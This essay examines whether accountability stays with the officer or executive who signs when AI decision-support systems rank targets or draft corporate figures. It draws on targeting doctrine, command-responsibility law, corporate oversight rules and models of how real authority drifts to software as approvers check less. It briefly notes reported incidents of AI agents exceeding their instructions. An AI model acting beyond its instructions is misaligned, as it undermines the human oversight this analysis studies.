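# Accountability and Formal Authority When AI Shapes Military and Corporate Decisions

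## How armies and companies tie each decision to a named person

Armies and large companies divide their work among thousands of people, but they make a named person responsible for each important decision. A commander approves a strike, and a chief executive and a chief financial officer sign the accounts. If the strike kills the wrong people or the accounts prove false, investigators know whom to question first. Armies and companies now use AI for much of the work that precedes these decisions. Software such as the US military's Maven Smart System helps staff find and rank targets, and companies use AI to sort claims, estimate figures and draft recommendations. Ranks, job titles and signature blocks have not changed, but people disagree about whether accountability still rests with the person who signs. Understanding that disagreement requires knowing what that person is supposed to do.

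### From a fuel depot to a strike list

Suppose an analyst at a US joint headquarters, which commands forces from several services, notices a fuel depot that seems to supply an enemy airfield. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the process from noticing the depot to bombing it into six phases. Instructors were still teaching the same six phases in August 2026, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026).

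In the first phase, before the analyst has seen anything, the joint force commander issues objectives, priorities and criteria, and decides whether to delegate the power to validate targets or to approve the final list.

The next step is target development. The analyst opens an electronic folder for the depot, and colleagues add what it contributes to the airfield, how long the enemy would need to replace it, what reserves it holds and its exact location. When the folder meets the required standard, the depot moves to a list of candidates. If the commander sees a high risk that the staff have misidentified a place or that civilians also use it, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that vetting clarifies the uncertainty but is not meant "to reduce or share in the risk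 of a strike". A validation board then checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. Staff also keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to the target, and trained, certified staff estimate the collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their property. The estimate informs the decision, but the doctrine does not allow a mechanical process or a casualty figure alone to settle whether to strike. If the concern about civilian harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre, the decision passes from the headquarters to the secretary of defense or the president.

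The joint force commander decides only in the fourth phase. Planners present a draft list of targets in order of priority, and the commander approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. This makes the commander the approver, the person who must consent before a recommendation takes effect. The approver normally receives a briefing that summarises a plan a subordinate commander has already accepted, and a commander who works from the briefing alone does not read the depot's folder.

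In the fifth phase, the units that will carry out the attack receive their orders, and their planners and crews must check that the target's identity and location still match the folder. In the sixth, staff assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

Several people have therefore judged the depot before the commander does. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) explains that a military lawyer reviews targets at each echelon, and that targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify them. But they mostly work from the same folder, so five checks can amount to little more than one. According to the same analysis, a legal review that starts from outdated data will not reveal the underlying error.

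Some targets appear during current operations, usually within the running 24-hour period, too late for this procedure. Staff then switch to what the doctrine calls dynamic targeting, which has a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete most of these steps, with much less coordination and quicker approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff try to make up for the lost time by having commanders settle as much as possible in advance, and by placing authority with whichever headquarters has the best information and a direct line to the crew. Much of the judgment therefore happens before the target appears, when someone writes the criteria.

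### From an unpaid invoice to signed accounts

Suppose a manufacturer listed on a US stock exchange is closing its books for the year. An analyst in the finance department has to estimate how much of the money customers owe the company they will never pay. The analyst proposes a figure based on past losses, which customers are in trouble, and the state of the economy. A higher figure means a lower profit, so people above the analyst care about it.

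An analyst's manager checks the method used to produce an estimate. The controller, who runs the accounting department, puts the figure into the financial statements. An outside audit firm tests the larger estimates and samples the underlying records, and the audit committee, a group of directors, questions the auditors and managers. The chief executive and chief financial officer then certify in signed statements that the accounts and the controls behind them meet a legal standard. At least a majority of the directors also sign the annual report.

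Hardly any of these signatories have looked at an invoice. They rely on internal control, the procedures a company uses to check that its records and actions are correct and authorised by the right people. For example, the employee who adds a supplier to the payment system cannot also approve payments to that supplier. Much like the commander with the briefing, the chief financial officer relies on what other people have examined, and signing turns their work into a decision of the organisation.

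### Authority, accountability and liability

The commander and the chief financial officer both hold formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, which comes with a rank, an office or a contract. Real authority is effective control over what the organisation decides, whoever holds the formal right. Usually the same person has both. But when a commander approves whatever list a trusted deputy prepares, the commander keeps formal authority while the deputy exercises real authority. Armies and companies were familiar with this arrangement long before they had software.

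Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An officer may answer to a superior, an investigating board or a court-martial; an executive may answer to the directors, a regulator or a judge. Liability is the narrower legal exposure to punishment or damages, and it arises only if a court or regulator finds that particular conditions hold. A captain whose ship runs aground can be accountable without being liable, because a navy can relieve a captain who broke no law.

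Neither works well without an audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on what information. US auditing standards contain a good practical test. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to tell from the working papers what the auditors did and concluded, who did the work, who reviewed it, and on what dates. The depot's electronic folder has a similar use because it keeps the intelligence, planning and legal material on a target in one place.

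### Delegation and the law of command

Armies delegate authority and responsibility down the chain of command, from superior to subordinate, but the superior also remains responsible for the result. The U.S. Army's *AR 600–20* (2025) states, "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." A colonel may give a captain the authority to approve something and may hold the captain to account for it, but the colonel still answers for what the captain does.

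Each link in the military chain of command is a person with a rank, but the services differ on which ranks qualify. The U.S. Army reserves command for commissioned and warrant officers, while the Marine Corps also allows noncommissioned officers to hold it (NDU Press, 2017). The Army's regulation (undated edition) bars every civilian except the President from exercising command.

The rule that a commander is "responsible for everything" concerns careers and discipline. To convict a commander of a crime, a prosecutor must prove a specific offence, such as dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice. According to Just Security, this requires showing that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused meant to hit civilians. The offence applies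 only to people in uniform, not to civilian officials or employees of the company that supplied the software.

International law also makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, a doctrine called command responsibility. Its modern form goes back to *In re Yamashita* (1946), in which a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a military commission could convict General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines, for failing to control troops who committed mass atrocities. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the atrocities. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had themselves destroyed the communications and organisation Yamashita needed to control his troops.

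Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, now spells out the elements. For a military commander a prosecutor has to establish that:

- the forces that committed the crimes were under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control;
- the commander knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing crimes or were about to;
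- the commander did not do everything necessary and reasonable that he or she had the power to do, whether to prevent the crimes, to stop them or to refer them for investigation and prosecution;
- the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

Prosecutors must meet a harder test for other superiors, such as a minister or the head of a company. They must show that the superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, not just that the superior should have known. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control. The textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* treats this difference in the required state of mind as the core of the treaty's two-track approach. Just Security gives the "consciously disregarded" wording as the test for commanders,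 but the treaty applies it to civilian superiors.

Article 28 covers anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", so a court considers who had real control as well as who held formal rank. It applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a crime before the court requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake about what a building contains will usually leave no underlying crime for the superior to have failed to prevent. Command responsibility is a rule about commanders who let their troops commit atrocities, and it fits badly with a staff that believed a wrong recommendation from software. The United States has not joined the treaty.

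### Directors, executives and senior managers

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs a large share of big American companies, requires a board to manage the business or direct those who do, and requires each director to be "a natural person". The provision doesn't give a reason, but it is probably to do with how courts treat directors. Directors owe the company care and loyalty, and to decide whether they met those duties, a judge has to ask what somebody knew and whether that person acted in good faith. If another company could be a director, it would act through whichever employee it sent to the meeting, and shareholders would first have to find out whose judgement they were challenging. The rule also keeps software off the board, but it doesn't restrict what directors read before they vote. Like commanders, directors may trust work they haven't done themselves,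 and Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and carefully chosen experts.

Directors must set up and heed a system for reporting serious risks. This oversight duty dates from the Delaware case *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark was a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over, among other things, illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system that the board considers adequate. They are not liable for a poor system unless there is a sustained or systematic failure to exercise oversight, and Allen thought this was perhaps the hardest claim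 in company law for a shareholder to win.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court put the duty of oversight in the form lawyers use today. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In 2023, a Delaware judge extended the duty to officers in a case about the former head of human resources at McDonald's. An officer's duty normally covers their own department, so a head of claims, for example, must report warning signs that come up in claims.

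Congress went further with company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It passed the Act after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, whose chiefs said they had not known about the false bookkeeping. Three sections of the Act are mainly responsible for making named executives answerable for the accounts.

| Section | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
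| 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, every quarter and every year | Certify that they have reviewed the report; that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood and presents the finances fairly; that they are responsible for the controls and have evaluated them; and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls |
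| 404 | Management every year, and the outside auditor at larger companies | Management assesses whether internal control over financial reporting is effective; the auditor gives a separate opinion |
| 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer, with each report that contains financial statements | Certify that the report complies with securities law and presents the finances fairly, on pain of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison for a knowingly false certificate, or $5 million and 20 years for a wilful one |

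Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes ignorance a weaker excuse for executives who sign off on a company's accounts. They certify the accounts only to the best of their knowledge, which by itself would reward ignorance. But they also certify that they designed controls to bring material information to their attention, or had others design them. An executive who claims not to have known about a problem therefore has to account for the controls. Section 404 requires an outside auditor, at least at larger companies, to test whether those controls over the accounts work. The audit firm signs in its own name, but since 2017 it has also had to file the name of the partner who led the audit.

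British financial regulators have taken the idea of the named person furthest. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on the banking crisis concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A regulator must approve each person who takes up a senior management function, such as chief executive, head of risk or head of operations. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that lists what they are in charge of. Banks and the larger firms must also map who is responsible for what, so that someone is responsible for every activity. Managers can share a responsibility, but the regulators expect one person to hold each unless the firm can justify another arrangement.

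If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager by showing that the breach occurred, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Under Parliament's original rule, managers would have had to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that rule in May 2016, two months after the regime began for banks.

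These rules differ most in how they treat a person who did not know. A military commander under Article 28 and a British senior manager can both breach their duties by failing to find out. A civilian superior under Article 28 and a Delaware director risk liability mainly if they deliberately ignored a problem, and the criminal penalties of section 906 apply only to a signer who knew that the report was false. So if a system filters out a warning before it reaches the top, a director may be excused while a bank's head of operations may still have to justify not knowing about it.

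### What a signature takes for granted

All of these rules assume that the person who signs had the information, the time and the power to refuse.

Lawmakers wrote two of those conditions, information and power, into the rules. Information appears in what a commander "should have known" and in the controls that executives certify under section 302. Power appears in the measures "within his or her power" of Article 28 and in the commander's right to reject a target list. Murphy objected in *Yamashita* that the court had assumed a power the accused had lost. The rules cover time only through words like "reasonable", and none sets a minimum number of minutes for a target or a page of accounts. On paper, a commander who spends an hour on five targets gives the same approval as one who spends an hour on five hundred.

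AI can strain these conditions in different ways, depending on where it sits in the process. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, mention reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone has operated this way. Nobody approves the individual target, so any inquiry has to go back to whoever chose to build, buy or launch the weapon. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, which a person then approves. Trabucco and Larsen see AI in current wars moving towards decision support, from a tool inside single weapons to a part of how headquarters plan and command. Most of what follows concerns decision-support systems, which are also the kind that companies use. With these systems, the approver holds the same rank and signs the same form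 as before, and every rule described above still applies as if a human analyst had made the recommendation.

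## The view that whoever signs stays responsible, whatever tools they used

Many officers, lawyers and regulators think a commander who approves a target is rightly responsible for it, whether the recommendation came from an analyst or from software. They think the same of a manager who approves a loan or a set of accounts. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, wrote that the accountability and obligations of the people in command "are not lessened by such advances in the tools of battle". Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, also urges the US military to build command systems in which software takes the initiative in some phases of a battle while people supervise. On this view, an army could hand over much of the work to software while its commanders remained responsible.

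### Punishment, choice and the reason to check

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can punish a machine. A navy can relieve a captain and a court can imprison a chief executive, but software has no rank, salary or liberty to lose. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a model that gave a bad recommendation, which may prevent the next mistake but leaves the victims of the last one with nobody to hold to account. An IBM training slide, usually dated to 1979, said that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Most people who hold the view today agree that a computer can't be held accountable, but they accept that AI will do much of the work of deciding, provided that a person answers for the result.

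Supporters of this view add that a person always chose to use the system. People bought it, let it rank targets or score borrowers, and approved its output. Armies already hold commanders responsible for the work of their human staff. Software is in one respect the easier case, because none of the blame can shift to a program, whereas some can shift to a careless deputy, whom a court-martial can try as well as the commander.

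Holding the signer responsible also gives managers a reason to check software recommendations. If managers could escape blame by showing that the software had recommended a decision, even a bad recommendation would protect them, and they would have a reason to buy systems that looked authoritative and to avoid questioning them. A fixed rule removes that reason. If checking a recommendation lowers the chance of a punishable mistake by *d*, and the manager would lose *L* from the mistake, then checking is worth *d* × *L* to the manager, who will do it whenever that exceeds the time and trouble involved.

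This is a good argument, but it depends on both *L* and *d*. A legislature or an army can raise *L* by making penalties harsher, but *d* depends on what the approver can find out before the decision is due. If a check barely changes the odds, a harsher penalty gives the approver a reason to refuse recommendations wholesale or avoid the job, but little reason to check more carefully.

### What armed forces require

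The main American policy on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which require personnel to exercise judgment and care "while remaining responsible" for how they develop, deploy and use AI.

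The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for members of Congress, explains that "human judgment" requires someone to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon. The weapon can then operate by itself, without a human in the loop to approve each attack. The policy therefore makes a person responsible even if that person did not choose the target.

The directive helps commanders understand what a weapon will do. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before the forces field them. The services must train operators and commanders to understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations". But these requirements apply to weapons, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*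 that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The ethical principles, by contrast, cover the department's AI capabilities in general. A commander who relies on targeting software therefore remains responsible, but cannot count on the directive for the testing and training that would help in meeting that responsibility.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to extend the directive to such software and to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, would pursue the same goal by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

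On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to go by. The secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but notifying them does not make the change public.

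In a sentence about free speech, surveillance and privacy, the memorandum states that commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable". This sounds like an endorsement of the view, but the sentence does not concern targeting. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary asking what would protect troops and civilians if the revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His questions covered friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems as well as by weapons. Anyone who holds the view has reason to share this worry, because shorter testing would leave the same officer responsible but with less reason for confidence.

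The Senate Armed Services Committee put the principle into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft requires systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona sponsored the provision. The draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would extend the rules beyond weapons to headquarters work. But the text does not spell out what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

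US Central Command, which ran the 2026 campaign against Iran, also said publicly that AI tools help its staff handle data and that people make the final decision. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Bloomberg, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, although several headquarters can work at once and staff had presumably approved many of the targets before the war began. Central Command's assurance does not cover how long each person had to decide. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

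Australia takes this view most directly. Under its defence AI policy, issued in March 2026, accountability cannot pass to a technology. The policy also requires that any use of AI be lawful, follow a set of values-based principles and have controls proportionate to the risk, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. The same article compares the wording used by Australia's allies, including Britain's requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and the NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". These statements differ on procedure and training, but all keep a person answerable.

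### The same rule in companies

The best-known corporate example is a dispute over a plane ticket. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, according to another page of its website, and it refused to pay.

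In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The member found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. The member also found that Moffatt did not have to check one page of the site against another.

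The ruling supports the claim that responsibility cannot pass to the tool, but it held a company liable, not a manager, and so leaves open which person inside the company should be held responsible. It also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

Financial regulators go further, because their rules already require firms to make particular people responsible. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers, wrote in its oversight reports for 2025 and 2026 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. Those rules require a firm to put a registered supervisor in charge of each line of business, even if software drafts the advice. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority announced in September 2025 that it planned no new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Senior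 Managers Regime. A senior manager must therefore take the same reasonable steps to prevent a breach whether the department uses AI or clerks.

What counts as reasonable is less clear. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about the AI they are responsible for. Everyone involved agreed that the managers were accountable, but the committee wanted to know what this required of them.

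### Ninety seconds to approve a target

The article on The Cove raises the same problem in a much harder, hypothetical setting. An Australian commander is in a coalition headquarters at 2.47 in the morning when a partner country's AI model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, have spent sixteen hours building a picture of activity around the target. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or Australia's, puts one improvised question to the partner's intelligence staff, and authorises the strike. It hits the right target, and the estimate of civilian harm proves correct.

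According to the article, the commander must take responsibility for recommendations "they neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". Australia's policy sets out principles, but published Australian doctrine has not yet defined the standard a commander must meet when approving an AI recommendation under such conditions.

The phrase "should have known" does not easily fill the gap. In command responsibility it refers to crimes by a commander's troops, and in dereliction of duty it refers to the accused's own duty, not to a system's error rate. The error rate is relevant to the more general question of whether the commander acted as a reasonable commander would have with the information available.

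The confidence score on the screen is of little help here. A score of 0.94 can mean that 6 in every 100 such recommendations are wrong, but only if someone has checked the model's scores against what turned out to be true, for this kind of target, under similar conditions, since the model was last changed. If that check confirms the figure, a commander who approves fifty recommendations should expect about three mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is about 4.5% (0.94^50), so the commander can be nearly certain that at least one target is wrong without knowing which.

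Knowing about a 6% error rate would surely not support an accusation that the commander knowingly struck a school, because a general error rate is not a warning about a particular building. An accusation of carelessness is more plausible, but a prosecutor would still need something to compare the 6% with. If human analysts working at the same speed are wrong 10% of the time, relying on the model might be the more careful choice. No law or doctrine discussed here sets an acceptable rate. At a minimum, a commander would need to know how often the system errs on this type of target, where it performs worst, how old its data are and whether anyone has tested the current version. A commander who had those facts and ignored them would struggle to plead ignorance.

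A commander can have a reliable account of an AI system's limits only if somebody else has produced one, and the Pentagon has been slow to build the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026 the Pentagon office had filled three of its ten posts. Of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were still unfinished in April. These findings make it harder to assume that every commander receives a reliable account of a system's limits, although the audit did not measure how well targeting software works.

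People who hold this view reply that using a system one does not understand is itself the fault. A driver who sets off without knowing whether the brakes work cannot plead ignorance after a crash. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar legal argument about AI agents, systems that act without a person approving each step. Negligence law requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it will happen. Published incidents have already shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Blycha and colleagues conclude that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so whoever deploys the agent cannot use it as an excuse. They apply this even to agents that employees use without permission, because directors have a duty to inform themselves about what goes on in the company.

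The reply answers much of the objection about knowledge. It moves the fault from the ninety seconds in which someone approves a target to the months in which someone chose the system, when there was time to test it, ask for error rates and turn it down. It also restores the incentive to demand the facts before accepting a system, since the officer will have to answer for it.

This argument does not carry over to every kind of liability. Blycha and colleagues rely mainly on negligence and directors' duties, often in Australian law, where failing to find out can be a breach. Delaware directors are liable for poor oversight only when their conduct is closer to bad faith, and a criminal conviction generally requires more than proof that the accused should have asked more questions.

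The reply also fits poorly with the officer on duty at 2.47, who did not choose the model, could not have tested it, and may be serving in a coalition whose other members have already accepted it. The Cove article reminds readers that they can say no, and every rule about signatures presupposes this power to refuse. But people can also die if an officer refuses to strike a target that is about to attack. And if approving a recommendation one cannot assess is a fault, the commander in the story was at fault even though the strike went well, and so was every other officer who approved targets from the same system that night. An army would be punishing bad luck if it disciplined only those whose strikes went wrong, but disciplining all of them would mean punishing officers for using the system it had given them.

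## The view that real control moves to the system while titles stay the same

The officer on duty at 2.47 may have acted as any careful person would. If recommendations are usually right and checking them takes time, it makes sense to check a few and approve the rest, and to check fewer as the recommendations improve. Some economists and AI researchers think this is how control leaves the person who signs. Nobody has to break a rule or lose a title. The officer can still refuse any target but has less and less reason to, and eventually an investigator can learn very little from the signature about who decided.

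The reasoning behind this view predates AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss who has the right to decide and a subordinate who often knows more, with company boards and division managers in mind. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. But a boss who knows too little will approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse, and real authority then passes to the subordinate.

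### Why a sensible approver checks less

Suppose an approver and an adviser face several options that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that nobody would choose without knowing which is which. The approver's best option is worth *B* to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth, on average, a fraction α of *B* to her. In the simplest case, only two options are relevant, one worth *B* to the approver and the other worth nothing, and α is the chance that she and the adviser prefer the same one.

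The approver finds out for herself which option is best with probability *E*, and raising *E* costs her effort. The adviser finds out with probability *e*. If the approver knows the answer, she takes her own best option and can ignore the advice. If only the adviser knows, she accepts the proposal, because something worth α*B* on average beats doing nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

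*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of checking

A little more checking gains her *B* in the extra cases where she now knows the answer, but in those cases she gives up the *e*α*B* she could have expected from relying on the adviser. The net gain is *B*(1 − α*e*), and she should keep going until the next bit of effort costs her that much. Aghion and Tirole allow any cost that rises more and more steeply. In the special case where checking costs *cE*²/2, the next bit of effort costs *cE*, so

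*E* = *B*(1 − α*e*)/*c*

as long as the result is below 1. A better adviser has a higher *e* or a higher α, and either one lowers *E*.

With *B* = 1, *c* = 2 and α = 0.9, if the adviser knows the answer half the time, the approver checks 27.5% of cases. The adviser's proposal goes through in another 36%, and in the remaining 36% neither knows enough to act. If the adviser knows the answer 95% of the time, the approver checks 7% of cases and the adviser decides 88%.

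| Adviser | Approver checks | Adviser decides | Approver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, α = 0.9 | 27.5% | 36% | 0.53 |
| *e* = 0.95, α = 0.9 | 7% | 88% | 0.86 |
| *e* = 0.95, α is 0.6 but the approver believes 0.9 | 7% | 88% | 0.60 |
| *e* = 0.95, α is 0.6 and the approver knows it | 21.5% | 75% | 0.62 |

Handing over most of her decisions has raised the approver's payoff from 0.53 to 0.86, so it would be odd to call her negligent. But if α is really 0.6, perhaps because the supplier has changed the software or an enemy has learned to disguise its depots, she should check 21.5% of cases. She still checks only 7%, because she chooses her effort based on what she believes about the adviser.

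Checking at the right rate would raise her payoff only from 0.60 to 0.62, because the extra checking takes away almost as much as it adds. Nearly all of the loss comes from having a worse adviser than she thought, so she would do far better to find that out and replace the adviser.

She may take a while to find out. She can compare her own answer with the adviser's only when both have one, which happens in about 7% of cases. Over 1,000 decisions that gives her about 69 comparisons, with 7 disagreements if α is 0.9 and 28 if it is 0.6. Over 100 decisions she should expect about one disagreement in the first case and three in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. An outsider who counted how often she overruled the adviser would find a rate below 3% in both cases. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that a subordinate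 may hold back proposals the boss would reject.

### Where software differs from a subordinate

In the 1997 model, α measures a conflict of interest. For example, a division manager may recommend the project that helps the manager's career. Software has no career to advance, so when it replaces the adviser, α has to represent its errors and any difference between the aims its makers built into it and the approver's own. The original model also treats α as known, so an approver who believes α is 0.9 when it is actually 0.6 is an addition to the model, though a plausible one.

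Human advisers also respond to the approver. If *b* is what the adviser gains when a favourite project goes ahead, the adviser's effort satisfies (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), where *g*′(*e*) is the burden of trying a little harder. An adviser who expects the boss to overrule a proposal puts less work into it. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because a boss with no time to interfere encourages initiative. Overruling software doesn't reduce its effort, so an army that overloads its commanders gives up control without getting more initiative from the software.

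A third assumption, and the one that matters most for the use of force, is that the approver at worst gains nothing by accepting a proposal. If a wrong approval instead does five times as much harm as a right one does good, a recommendation that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With *e* at 0.95, she should then check 31% of cases rather than 7%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, an unchecked recommendation is worth nothing on average, and if the harm is any greater, she should refuse everything she hasn't checked.

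Destroying a school instead of a depot probably exceeds that threshold. So a commander cannot use the model to justify approving lethal recommendations without review on the ground that they are usually right. But the approver takes the harm into account only if she cares about it or expects to answer for it, and the people harmed are usually outside the organisation. This strengthens the case for penalties.

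### Workload and urgency

Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a boss with *m* subordinates, each handling a separate decision, where the cost depends on her total effort. With the same cost function, the checking rate becomes *B*(1 − α*e*)/(*cm*). Total checking stays the same as the number of decisions grows, so if there are ten times as many decisions, each gets a tenth of the attention. In the example with the better adviser, the checking rate falls from 7% to 0.7%. An organisation that uses AI to produce more recommendations without adding approvers can therefore shift control to the software even if the quality of the recommendations stays the same.

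They treat urgency separately. The approver receives a proposal and can investigate before she acts, but each moment of delay costs some of the benefit. If a right choice yields a steady benefit until a deadline *T*, and she doesn't otherwise discount the future, she should approve without any check whenever

α/(1 − α) ≥ *fT*

where *f* is the rate at which an investigation would turn up the answer at the start. With α at 0.9, the left side is 9. If she has the ninety seconds of the coalition commander, checking pays only if she has a better than one in ten chance of settling the matter in each of the first seconds. Hardly any check on a target is that quick.

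This again assumes that a wrong approval does no harm beyond the missed benefit, so it is a poor guide to whether the commander should fire. It does explain why deadlines so strongly affect whether approvers check. A fixed fuel depot will usually still be there in an hour, so a headquarters that sets a ninety-second limit on such a target needlessly removes the approver's reason to check.

### When a better system makes the organisation worse off

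Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to AI by having the boss own the AI rather than putting it in the adviser's place. The AI finds the boss's best option with probability *E* and takes no effort to run. A human agent, such as a hiring manager or the driver of a partly self-driving truck, still has to work to learn anything. The boss does no checking herself and decides only whether the AI or the human has final authority.

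If the AI makes the final decision, the human's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, which happens in a share 1 − *E* of cases. The human therefore tries less as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the human the final decision encourages more effort, because the human can then act on what they have learned even if the AI also has an answer. But the human can still fall back on the AI, and often will.

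A better AI can therefore leave the boss worse off. Suppose effort again has a quadratic cost and the human's gain from a favourite project is 1. Under an AI with the last word, the human then finds an answer with probability 1 − *E*, and the boss receives

*EB* + (1 − *E*)²α*B*

With *B* = 1 and α = 0.9, she gets 0.90 without AI. An AI that finds her best option 44% of the time lowers this to 0.72, because the human then finds an answer in only 56% of cases. At 80% she gets 0.84, and she does better than without AI only once the success rate exceeds about 89%. In general, each improvement in the AI hurts her while its success rate is below 1 − 1/(2α), and she would rather have no AI while it is below 2 − 1/α. Letting the human decide doesn't solve this, because she then still loses from having the AI unless *E* is at least α.

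These figures depend on a special case, which generously assumes that a human working alone always finds an answer. Athey and colleagues also show that improving the AI always helps if people's effort responds only mildly to it, or if the human's aims differ enough from the boss's. Their result is a warning about one possibility, but one that accuracy tests on the software alone would miss. A headquarters might measure a real improvement in its targeting model and not notice that the analyst who used to catch outdated folders has stopped looking for them.

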